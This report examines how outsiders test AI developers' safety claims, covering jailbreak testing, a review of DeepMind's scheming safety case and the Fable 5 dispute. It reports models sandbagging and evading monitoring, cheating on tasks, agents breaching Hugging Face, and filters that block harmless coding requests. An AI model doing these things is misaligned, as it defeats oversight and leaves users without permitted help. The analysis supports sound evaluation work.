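# Incentives for independent testing of AI developers' safety claims

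## What a challenge to a safety claim is, and why outsiders make few of them

Companies that develop large AI models tell the public how dangerous those models are and how they limit the danger. A safety claim is a statement that a model, a safeguard or a practice keeps a named risk below a stated level. Customers, regulators and the public rely on these claims because they cannot see inside the companies, and the company making a claim has usually run most of the tests behind it. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still did much of the testing internally (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

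Outsiders can test the claims too. A challenge is evidence from an outsider that a claim is false or unsupported. It becomes a verified challenge once someone other than the challenger has reproduced it and judged that it refutes the claim.

### What developers claim, and where

Some safety claims are about what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model, with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model below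 CB-2 too, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. An error in the judgment on Mythos 5.1 would therefore also weaken the case for the judgment on Opus 5.5.

Other claims concern safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model past its safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's refusals, though OpenAI places further filters behind them. The figure covers only the attacks that OpenAI chose to include, and a real attacker picks different ones.

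Claims about company practice are harder for outsiders to test. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra that it monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses software tools in external deployment, and that new models must pass an evaluation of alignment (the degree to which a model does what its developer intends) before staff may use them internally. Anyone with an account can try to get past Astra's refusals, but they cannot find out by prompting the model whether the monitors are running.

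Developers publish most of these claims in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. The cards draw on safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a company defines levels of risk in advance and commits to precautions for each. A few developers also publish something like a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 7 is that Anthropic's own analysis of the threats is sufficient. Anthropic then lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A numbered claim is much easier to challenge than a general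 assurance.

However, general assurances are common. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cited a 2024 index that scored major developers on openness. Developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures against them. Those figures are two years old, but they suggest that outsiders have to work out what a developer has claimed, and on what evidence, before they can test anything.

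### Who can challenge a claim

An independent tester works without a contract with the developer. Gray Swan, a security startup that publishes a tracker of risks in leading models, comes close to this. UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* that Gray Swan found models cheated on tasks to get a high score at rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, but it has also developed twelve safety tests with Nvidia, whose models appear in the same rankings.

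An evaluator tests by agreement with the developer, and an embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to internal systems and people. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, is the best-known evaluator. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic cited METR's tests as consistent with its own view of the model's research abilities. Contracts with developers raise questions about evaluators' independence, and evaluators have proposed a minimum standard for themselves. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that an embedded evaluator not be owned by developers, have no other significant business with them and receive no payment that depends on its findings.

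Rival developers have the skill and computing power to test each other, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so once by agreement. But a rival profits from a damaging result, so readers have reason to discount its findings. Customers have a direct stake in whether a safeguard works, but few employ people who could check.

Employees' evidence also counts as a challenge once it leaves the company, even though they are insiders. They are often the only people who know whether a developer does what it claims to do. The law protects them unevenly. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower statutes cover reports of law-breaking, but a developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

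Governments also test models, and they can take developers to court. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 included cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit challenges OpenAI's claims about its practices, but its allegations have not yet been proven.

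### Why they test too little

When a tester finds a flaw, nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Users are safer, the developer can fix the flaw, and other developers learn from it, since jailbreaks that work on one model often work on others. The tester pays for the staff, the computing and the failed attempts. The result also goes out of date quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and of its successor on 9 November, so outsiders had ten weeks to test Fable 5.1 while it was the company's newest Fable model.

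The developer decides who gets access to its models and for how long. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to Astra before its release, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio received four and cut the scope of its work. The standard it follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. An agreement for longer access does not remove the developer's control. Mother Jones noted in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may choose which of its staff one group of embedded evaluators speaks to. People who test without any agreement are bound by terms of service that often forbid safety research. Bommasani and colleagues describe this as an implied threat to ban, or even sue, people who demonstrate flaws.

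A tester who reports a critical finding can also lose future work. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. The disclosure is evidence of pressure but does not show that METR has ever softened a result. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

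These costs and benefits combine into a simple condition for taking part. An outsider will test a claim when

p × R + V > C + L + A

Here p is the chance of a successful challenge and R is the reward for one. V is the value of the reputation the tester can expect to gain, C is the cost of testing, L is the expected cost of legal trouble, and A is the expected value of the access the tester may lose.

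In this hypothetical example, a small team would spend $40,000 on testing. It gives itself a 10% chance of earning a $50,000 bounty (a payment promised in advance for a flaw that meets published criteria), and it values the reputation at $10,000. It also sees a 1% chance of a legal dispute that would cost $500,000 and a 10% chance of losing access worth $150,000. Its expected benefit is $5,000 + $10,000 = $15,000, and its expected cost is $40,000 + $5,000 + $15,000 = $60,000, so it doesn't run the test. If a successful challenge would spare the public $2 million in harm, the test would be worth $200,000 in expectation to everyone else, five times what it costs to run.

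A sponsor who changes only the prize has to raise it above $500,000 before this team will start. A safe harbour is a promise or law that good-faith testers will not be sued or banned if they follow stated rules. If one removed both the legal risk and the threat to access, the prize would still have to exceed $300,000. If the developer also gave the team better tools, so that testing cost $20,000 and the chance of success rose to 30%, the original $50,000 prize would be enough, because the team's expected gain of $25,000 would exceed its $20,000 cost. Other numbers would move these thresholds, but a tester always discounts a prize by the chance of winning it, and that chance depends heavily on the developer's decisions about access.

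The importance of each term depends on the challenger. An evaluator under contract collects a fee that covers C whatever the finding, so A matters most. For an employee, A is the job. A careful test that finds no problem does poorly under the condition, whoever runs it. It lends the claim some support, which the public should want to know about, but it earns no R and probably little V.

### The case for outside testing, and the doubt about the tests

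Bommasani and colleagues credit third-party evaluation with three strengths. The first is scale, because thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any developer employs or hires. The second is diversity, because people from other countries, institutions and disciplines find blind spots that a developer's staff share. The third is independence, by which they mean the absence of commercial and contractual ties. They count contractors as second parties, so much of their argument does not apply to evaluators under contract. The argument about scale also depends on people being willing to test. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour, which is some evidence of that willingness, though signing a letter takes much less effort than running a test.

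In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for a different kind of outsider, professional auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information. They consider public information insufficient because it rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They give two reasons not to let companies check their own work. First, a developer cannot foresee every way its system might do harm, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts. Second, the developer is racing for capability and market position while it judges whether its own product is too risky to sell, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. They also argue that if buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same claims at lower cost.

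Brundage and colleagues cite as precedents the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators left too much certification to the manufacturer, and Enron, which they treat as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. These analogies are suggestive, and the paper also offers some direct evidence: government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, and developers fixed them. This shows that testers with access find problems, but not how much risk they remove. Several of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate models and stand to gain from a larger market. Their December 2025 survey of the field was nonetheless critical. It found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, that those with more access worked under confidential contracts, and that the assessments were snapshots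 of systems that kept changing.

The opposite worry is that the tests are too immature to certify anything as safe, even when independent testers run them. Bommasani and colleagues themselves say that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks tests are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, because a test of several interacting agents has many more sources of variation than a test of one model. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that safety tests based on single prompts and refusal rates, which are standard, may miss how a model behaves over a long conversation.

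A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In adversarial experiments, OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI reports that Astra is generally less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, but the finding still weakens every claim that a developer tested for an ability and did not find it. Better access for outsiders would only partly help. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and at the highest level an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

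This worry counts more heavily against certificates than against challenges. One working jailbreak refutes the claim that no such jailbreak exists, even if the science of evaluation is poor, but a hundred failed attempts do not prove the claim. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block a release. If that proposal becomes law, regulators will have to decide what passing a test shows about a model's safety, and current tests provide poor support for that judgment.

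Challenges can also be wrong. A tester may provoke a failure in an artificial setting that no user would ever meet, or report an answer as dangerous when an expert would recognise it as useless. Mallen's doubt about whether results hold in other settings applies to alarming results as much as to reassuring ones, and a challenger seeking a reward has a motive to overlook it.

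## Writing a claim that can be tested, and deciding when it has been refuted

A judge can tell a sound challenge from a mistaken one only if everyone knows in advance which result would refute the claim. Developers often don't specify this. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards that greatly reduced the likelihood of misuse for cyber tasks. Even a tester who gets past those safeguards fifty times has not refuted the claim, because Anthropic gave no figure for the likelihood of misuse with or without them.

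Anthropic also made a narrower claim, that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the testers tried. Anthropic said the testing took thousands of hours, while CyberScoop reported a company figure of 1,000 hours, and neither figure accounts for the testers' skill or tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also mentions that Anthropic and its partners were still working on a standard definition of "universal jailbreak".

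### What a testable claim has to specify

To make a safety claim testable, a developer has to name the harm it covers. "Cyber misuse" could cover anything from a student's question about passwords to an attack on a power grid. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories. The model's filters should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). They let through some low-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and should let through benign ones, such as debugging. With this list, a tester can tell whether an answer shows a safeguard failure or is what Anthropic intended.

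The developer also has to identify which version of the whole system the claim covers. The system includes the filters, monitoring and software tools around the model, which the company can change without renaming the model. Customers' version of Fable 5 had a different filter on 1 July 2026 than on 9 June, so a jailbreak that worked on one version might fail on the other.

The amount of effort a tester is allowed matters because almost any safeguard can be broken with enough time and money. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI security, measures effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it attacked four models under identical conditions to find what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6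 Sol with the methods and money it used, but a better-funded attacker might.

Finally, the claim needs a threshold and a number of repetitions, since a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that a new filter blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. If the rate were exactly 99% and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Anthropic added that the few answers that slip through may lack the detail an attacker needs, so the claim must also specify which answers count as failures. Even if the filter stopped every attempt, a tester would need 299 attempts to be 95% confident that it lets through fewer than 1%.

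Take the hypothetical claim "Model M has strong safeguards against cyber misuse". A testable version could read:

> From 1 July to 30 September, Model M version 2.1, on the public chat service with the filters dated 1 July, resists universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. An outside tester with up to 200 hours, $10,000 and five accounts, who may use other AI models, will not find a method that works on at least 8 of 10 tasks from the published list of prohibited and high-risk uses. The tester sees sample tasks but not these ten. A method works on a task if at least 5 of 20 fresh attempts produce an answer that two outside specialists both judge more useful to an attacker than the best of 20 answers from Model N, a model already on the market. The specialists do not know which model wrote which answer.

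The ten hidden tasks stop a tester from tuning a method to the test, and the comparison with Model N excludes answers that an attacker could easily get elsewhere. Requiring at least 5 successes in 20 attempts makes it unlikely that a method passes by luck. On a given task, a method that succeeds 5% of the time would pass with a probability of about 0.3%, and one that succeeds half the time would pass with a probability above 99%.

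These choices also have drawbacks. A method that works one time in twenty doesn't refute the claim, yet an attacker who could try it sixty times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That threshold makes sense only if the developer cuts off accounts that keep triggering the filters. A developer could also set the effort limit so low that nobody could succeed, which would make the claim testable but nearly worthless. Customers should therefore read the $10,000 limit as part of the promise, because Model M's developer has made no claim about a criminal group willing to spend $1 million.

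*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses another wording, in which the developer claims that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated level of damage is no more than a stated percentage. A developer may be able to support this with more confidence than a claim that there is no risk, and a regulator can compare the figure with other risks. It is less useful to a challenger, who cannot observe the probability of a rare disaster and can only dispute the argument for the figure.

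### Attacking the argument in a safety case

Challengers attack a safety case with defeaters, which are pieces of information that undermine a step of the argument. A defeater might be a counterexample to a premise or a reason to think that a test measured the wrong thing. One defeater can leave the conclusion unsupported, even if the conclusion is true.

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 on scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) went through that argument step by step in *Lessons from External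 Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

If situational awareness and stealth are both necessary, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them. The reviewers objected that a model without situational awareness might find what it needs in documents that staff paste into its prompt, and that a model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If the reviewers are right, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both abilities.

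The demand for exceptional stealth depended on the further premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers challenged this premise with accidents in which one bad change got past ordinary controls. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it deployed faulty code. CrowdStrike is the stronger counterexample because Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm.

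The reviewers had to set their own threshold for severe harm because DeepMind had not defined it, and had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. They chose losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether the case covered only the model or included its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not name a measurable result that would invalidate it sooner.

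The reviewers also judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked dangerous levels of stealth and situational awareness in real use. DeepMind had mostly tested the model without the tools and other software that would surround it in practice, and had not ruled out that the model was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). DeepMind had listed several of the defeaters itself, including that its comparisons with human performance were few and noisy. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

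Six people did this work, each for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing it, so that no one's first impression would influence the others. Then they mapped ways a model might cause harm, divided the argument into branches, criticised one another's lists of defeaters and built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails. One counter-case was that no set of tests on a finished product can justify a decision this important without evidence about the developer's own processes, which aviation and nuclear regulators require. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the team.

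The review shows that DeepMind's argument did not support its conclusion. It doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm, and the reviewers did not test the model. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. If the case was a research exercise, some of the missing documents are less surprising. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-developed. Complaints that DeepMind did not follow the method's conventions therefore deserve less weight than the defeaters about stealth and oversight, which don't depend on any notation.

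For future reviews, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the developer give reviewers the purpose of the case, definitions of the system and its surroundings, its hazard analysis, and the parts of the case it considers weakest. Reviewers should form their own view of the risks before they read the developer's. They should exchange several rounds of questions and answers with the developer, and send a case back early if basic definitions are missing. Where material must stay secret, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. This looks feasible, since four person-months is under three weeks for six people working full-time, although several rounds would take longer.

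The developer's incentives are a greater obstacle. The reviewers could criticize DeepMind's safety case because it was unusually explicit for the industry, but they worried that publishing their criticism might discourage other companies from sharing their own safety cases. A company that publishes only general assurances avoids this sort of review, so a scheme that counts refutations against a developer has to count untestable claims against it too.

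### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic and the US government had no agreed test when they disagreed over Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved partners. On 11 June, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials with a report on how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) described a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government, but Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers.

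A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

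The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said that a trusted partner had reported a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials also complained that the company had released Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse that could have reviewed it. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

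Anthropic mainly defended itself by distinguishing narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. It had warned at the launch that narrow jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, and it argued that if one were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release anything. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. When Anthropic repeated the tests, it found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's post does not give the number of attempts, and the company had an obvious interest in the result.

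Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security and a pioneer of programmes that pay people to report software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had reworded a request the model refused, then done several more steps by hand. She considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

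Moussouris has long experience, sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, and said Anthropic was not paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter against the order, but she said her colleagues had not yet read the report, so their letter is good evidence of how much defenders valued the model but weak evidence about the finding.

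The companies that raised the alarm had mixed commercial interests. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Anthropic has committed to spend $100 billion on its cloud services, so Amazon stood to lose from the shutdown, which also affected its cloud customers. But Amazon also develops its own AI models. Axios did not name the other five companies, so outsiders cannot judge whether they wanted to hold back a competitor. Whatever Amazon's motives were, Anthropic could reproduce the behaviour in the report, so the remaining question was how much that behaviour mattered.

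On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with the new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris was therefore wrong that the behaviour could not be fixed, at least for that technique, but right about the drawback, since Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding.

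Nobody showed that Fable 5 had a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic's narrower claim was not refuted. Whether Amazon's finding counts as a failure of the safeguards depends on which claim is tested. Anthropic's July list includes exploit writing among the uses the filters should block, and its exception for things other models can do applies only to finding flaws. By that standard, Amazon found a real but small failure. If the claim was instead that Fable 5 gives attackers no abilities they could not get elsewhere, Anthropic's retests support it. The government appears to have judged the model by whether any bypass existed, and Anthropic by whether a bypass made attackers more dangerous.

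Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale, with Amazon among its partners, to prevent a repeat. A judge scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, each several times worse than the one below. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, it scores 0 and the judge stops there. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same answer would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

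On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score 0 as well. The comparison with other models is therefore the most important step, but the scale does not specify who runs it. A judge may raise the final level above the calculated score but never lower it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November. If developers adopt a common scale, they could state in a safety claim the highest level of jailbreak that it allows.

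### Who judges, and who has to prove what

The developer can judge a reported failure fastest, because it has the logs, knows which filters were running and can repeat a test the same day, but it is then judging its own claim. Anthropic, for example, now invites researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and reviews them itself. Shortly after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator said he had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic may well have been right, but readers had only the two parties' statements to go on.

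A government institute can handle classified or dangerous material that private testers should not hold. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Its agreement with the company on this point is some evidence of its independence, but a developer cannot rely on that in every dispute. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether security concerns or the administration's hostility to Anthropic had driven the order.

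A neutral panel avoids both conflicts of interest but takes time to assemble and needs secure access to the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels and independent examiners verify the safeguards. A scheme for challenges could divide the work in a similar way. The developer would answer a challenge within a fixed number of days. If the challenger disputed the answer, each side would name one panel member and those two would choose a third. A government institute would run any tests that needed secret material. Most challenges would then never reach the panel, which would keep its cost down.

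Who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome before anyone runs a test. If the developer had to prove every step of a safety case, hardly any case would survive. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). A full safety case has many more parts. Their result assumes that the parts are independent, and a developer could do better with several separate arguments for the same conclusion. But a challenger who had to prove that a model will cause a disaster could almost never succeed, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

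It makes more sense to have each side prove what it can prove more easily. For a jailbreak, the challenger would show that the method works under the conditions in the claim. The developer would then have to show, with tests the judge can repeat, that the answers the jailbreak produces give attackers nothing new. For a safety case, the challenger would have to state a specific defeater (a reason the argument may fail) with some evidence, and the developer would have to answer it or narrow the claim.

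Withdrawing a model from the market needs a separate rule, because waiting for a panel would be reckless if attackers were already using a universal jailbreak against hospitals. A government could order a short suspension when written evidence points to a severe breach, which would lapse unless a judge confirmed it within days. Under this rule, officials would have had to show Anthropic the report and explain why a narrow jailbreak justified an immediate shutdown.

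### Reproducing a result and appealing a verdict

To reproduce a jailbreak, the judge needs the full method, the date and model version, and a record of every attempt, including the failures. Without the failures, a challenger could try a thousand times and report only the three successes. The judge should repeat the method from new accounts, on tasks the challenger has not seen, and run the same requests on a comparison model. The developer has to keep the challenged version available to the judge, because a repair would otherwise destroy the evidence. A verdict that version 2.1 failed should stand even if version 2.2 fixes the flaw. How long the developer has to make repairs before publication is a separate question.

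A defeater needs a different check, in which a second reviewer reads the relevant step of the argument without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion, and then the two compare notes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues did a version of this when two of them each took a branch of DeepMind's argument and then criticised the other's findings. They also tried formal methods for weighing the evidence, and found that the exercise helped their own thinking but the results were not directly useful. A panel should therefore expect to give written reasons instead of a score.

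Anthropic got its models back through about two weeks of negotiation, with no independent body to hear its case. In its statement, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An appeal could be fairly simple, with different judges checking whether the first judges tested the right version, followed the stated threshold and graded the answers correctly. Challengers need the right to appeal as much as developers do, because a developer that judges its own claims can reject a sound finding with a one-sentence reply.

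### Deterring false and exaggerated challenges

If judges uphold exaggerated challenges, developers will tighten their filters, which will hurt ordinary users. The new filter on Fable 5 blocks harmless requests from programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute, and Moussouris has argued that overcautious safeguards leave defenders with weaker tools while attackers carry on.

Penalizing every failed challenge would discourage fabrication, but it would also hit honest testers hard. Suppose a judge rejects three in ten honest challenges, because a result does not repeat or specialists disagree about an answer. If testers lost a $10,000 deposit whenever a challenge was rejected, each honest challenge would cost $3,000 on average, on top of the costs of testing. If they lost it only when the judge found deliberate fabrication, and judges wrongly found it in one in a thousand honest cases,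 the average cost would be $10. A tester who invents results and expects to be caught half the time would still lose $5,000 on average. Even a refundable deposit excludes people who don't have $10,000 to spare, so a scheme could require one only from companies or from testers with a record of fabrication.

Exaggeration is more common than fabrication. It is also harder to punish fairly, because a tester can sincerely overrate a finding, so it is better to remove the reward for it. If the judge sets the severity level and any bounty depends on it, a tester gains nothing by calling a narrow jailbreak universal. The judge can also issue verdicts between success and failure, such as "reproduced, but outside the claim", which would have fitted Amazon's report if the claim had covered only universal jailbreaks.

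Challengers should also disclose their commercial interests, including any investment in the developer or a rival. A judge should respond to such interests by rerunning the tests without the challenger's help, not by rejecting the finding, since a jailbreak works regardless of who found it. A developer that dismisses a challenge the panel later upholds could pay the challenger's costs and publish the verdict beside the original claim.

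## Protecting outsiders who test without the developer's permission

Many outsiders would have to break a developer's terms of service to produce a challenge for a panel to judge, because those terms usually forbid users from getting harmful content out of the model for any reason. A company that objects can close the tester's account or sue.

### What has happened to testers, and what they fear

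*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot tell how many cases there were or how carefully the researchers had worked. The case it does describe involves a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Each suspension cost him a subscription, and the company's blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open another account.

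Lawsuits against good-faith testers are so far mostly a fear, and Longpre and colleagues cite no case in which an AI company sued one. In the closest example, OpenAI asked a court in 2024 to dismiss a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, partly on the ground that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. OpenAI was the defendant, but a tester could reasonably worry about the same accusation. Midjourney's terms at the time also warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You".

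Two American statutes give these fears a basis. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner allowed. A developer could argue that jailbreaking its model does this, though it is unclear whether a court would agree. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the act. That policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and it defines such research as a search for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not cover testing whether a model is biased or gives dangerous advice.

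The other statute is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The government reviews temporary exemptions every three years, and researchers asked for one to cover tests of AI systems' trustworthiness. The latest rule, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access* (2024), did not grant it, and the next is due in 2027. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption.

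The office also found too little evidence that section 1201 deterred researchers, as HackerOne explained in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection of such research, had argued that the office did not require evidence of lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters in earlier rounds. This is a fair point about consistency, but it also suggests that the council had few legal threats to cite.

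The Copyright Office's refusal to grant an exemption helped testers in one respect, because it implied that many of their methods don't breach section 1201. *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024) reports that the office said this explicitly about common AI research techniques. A court could still disagree, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. Even a full exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a tester's account.

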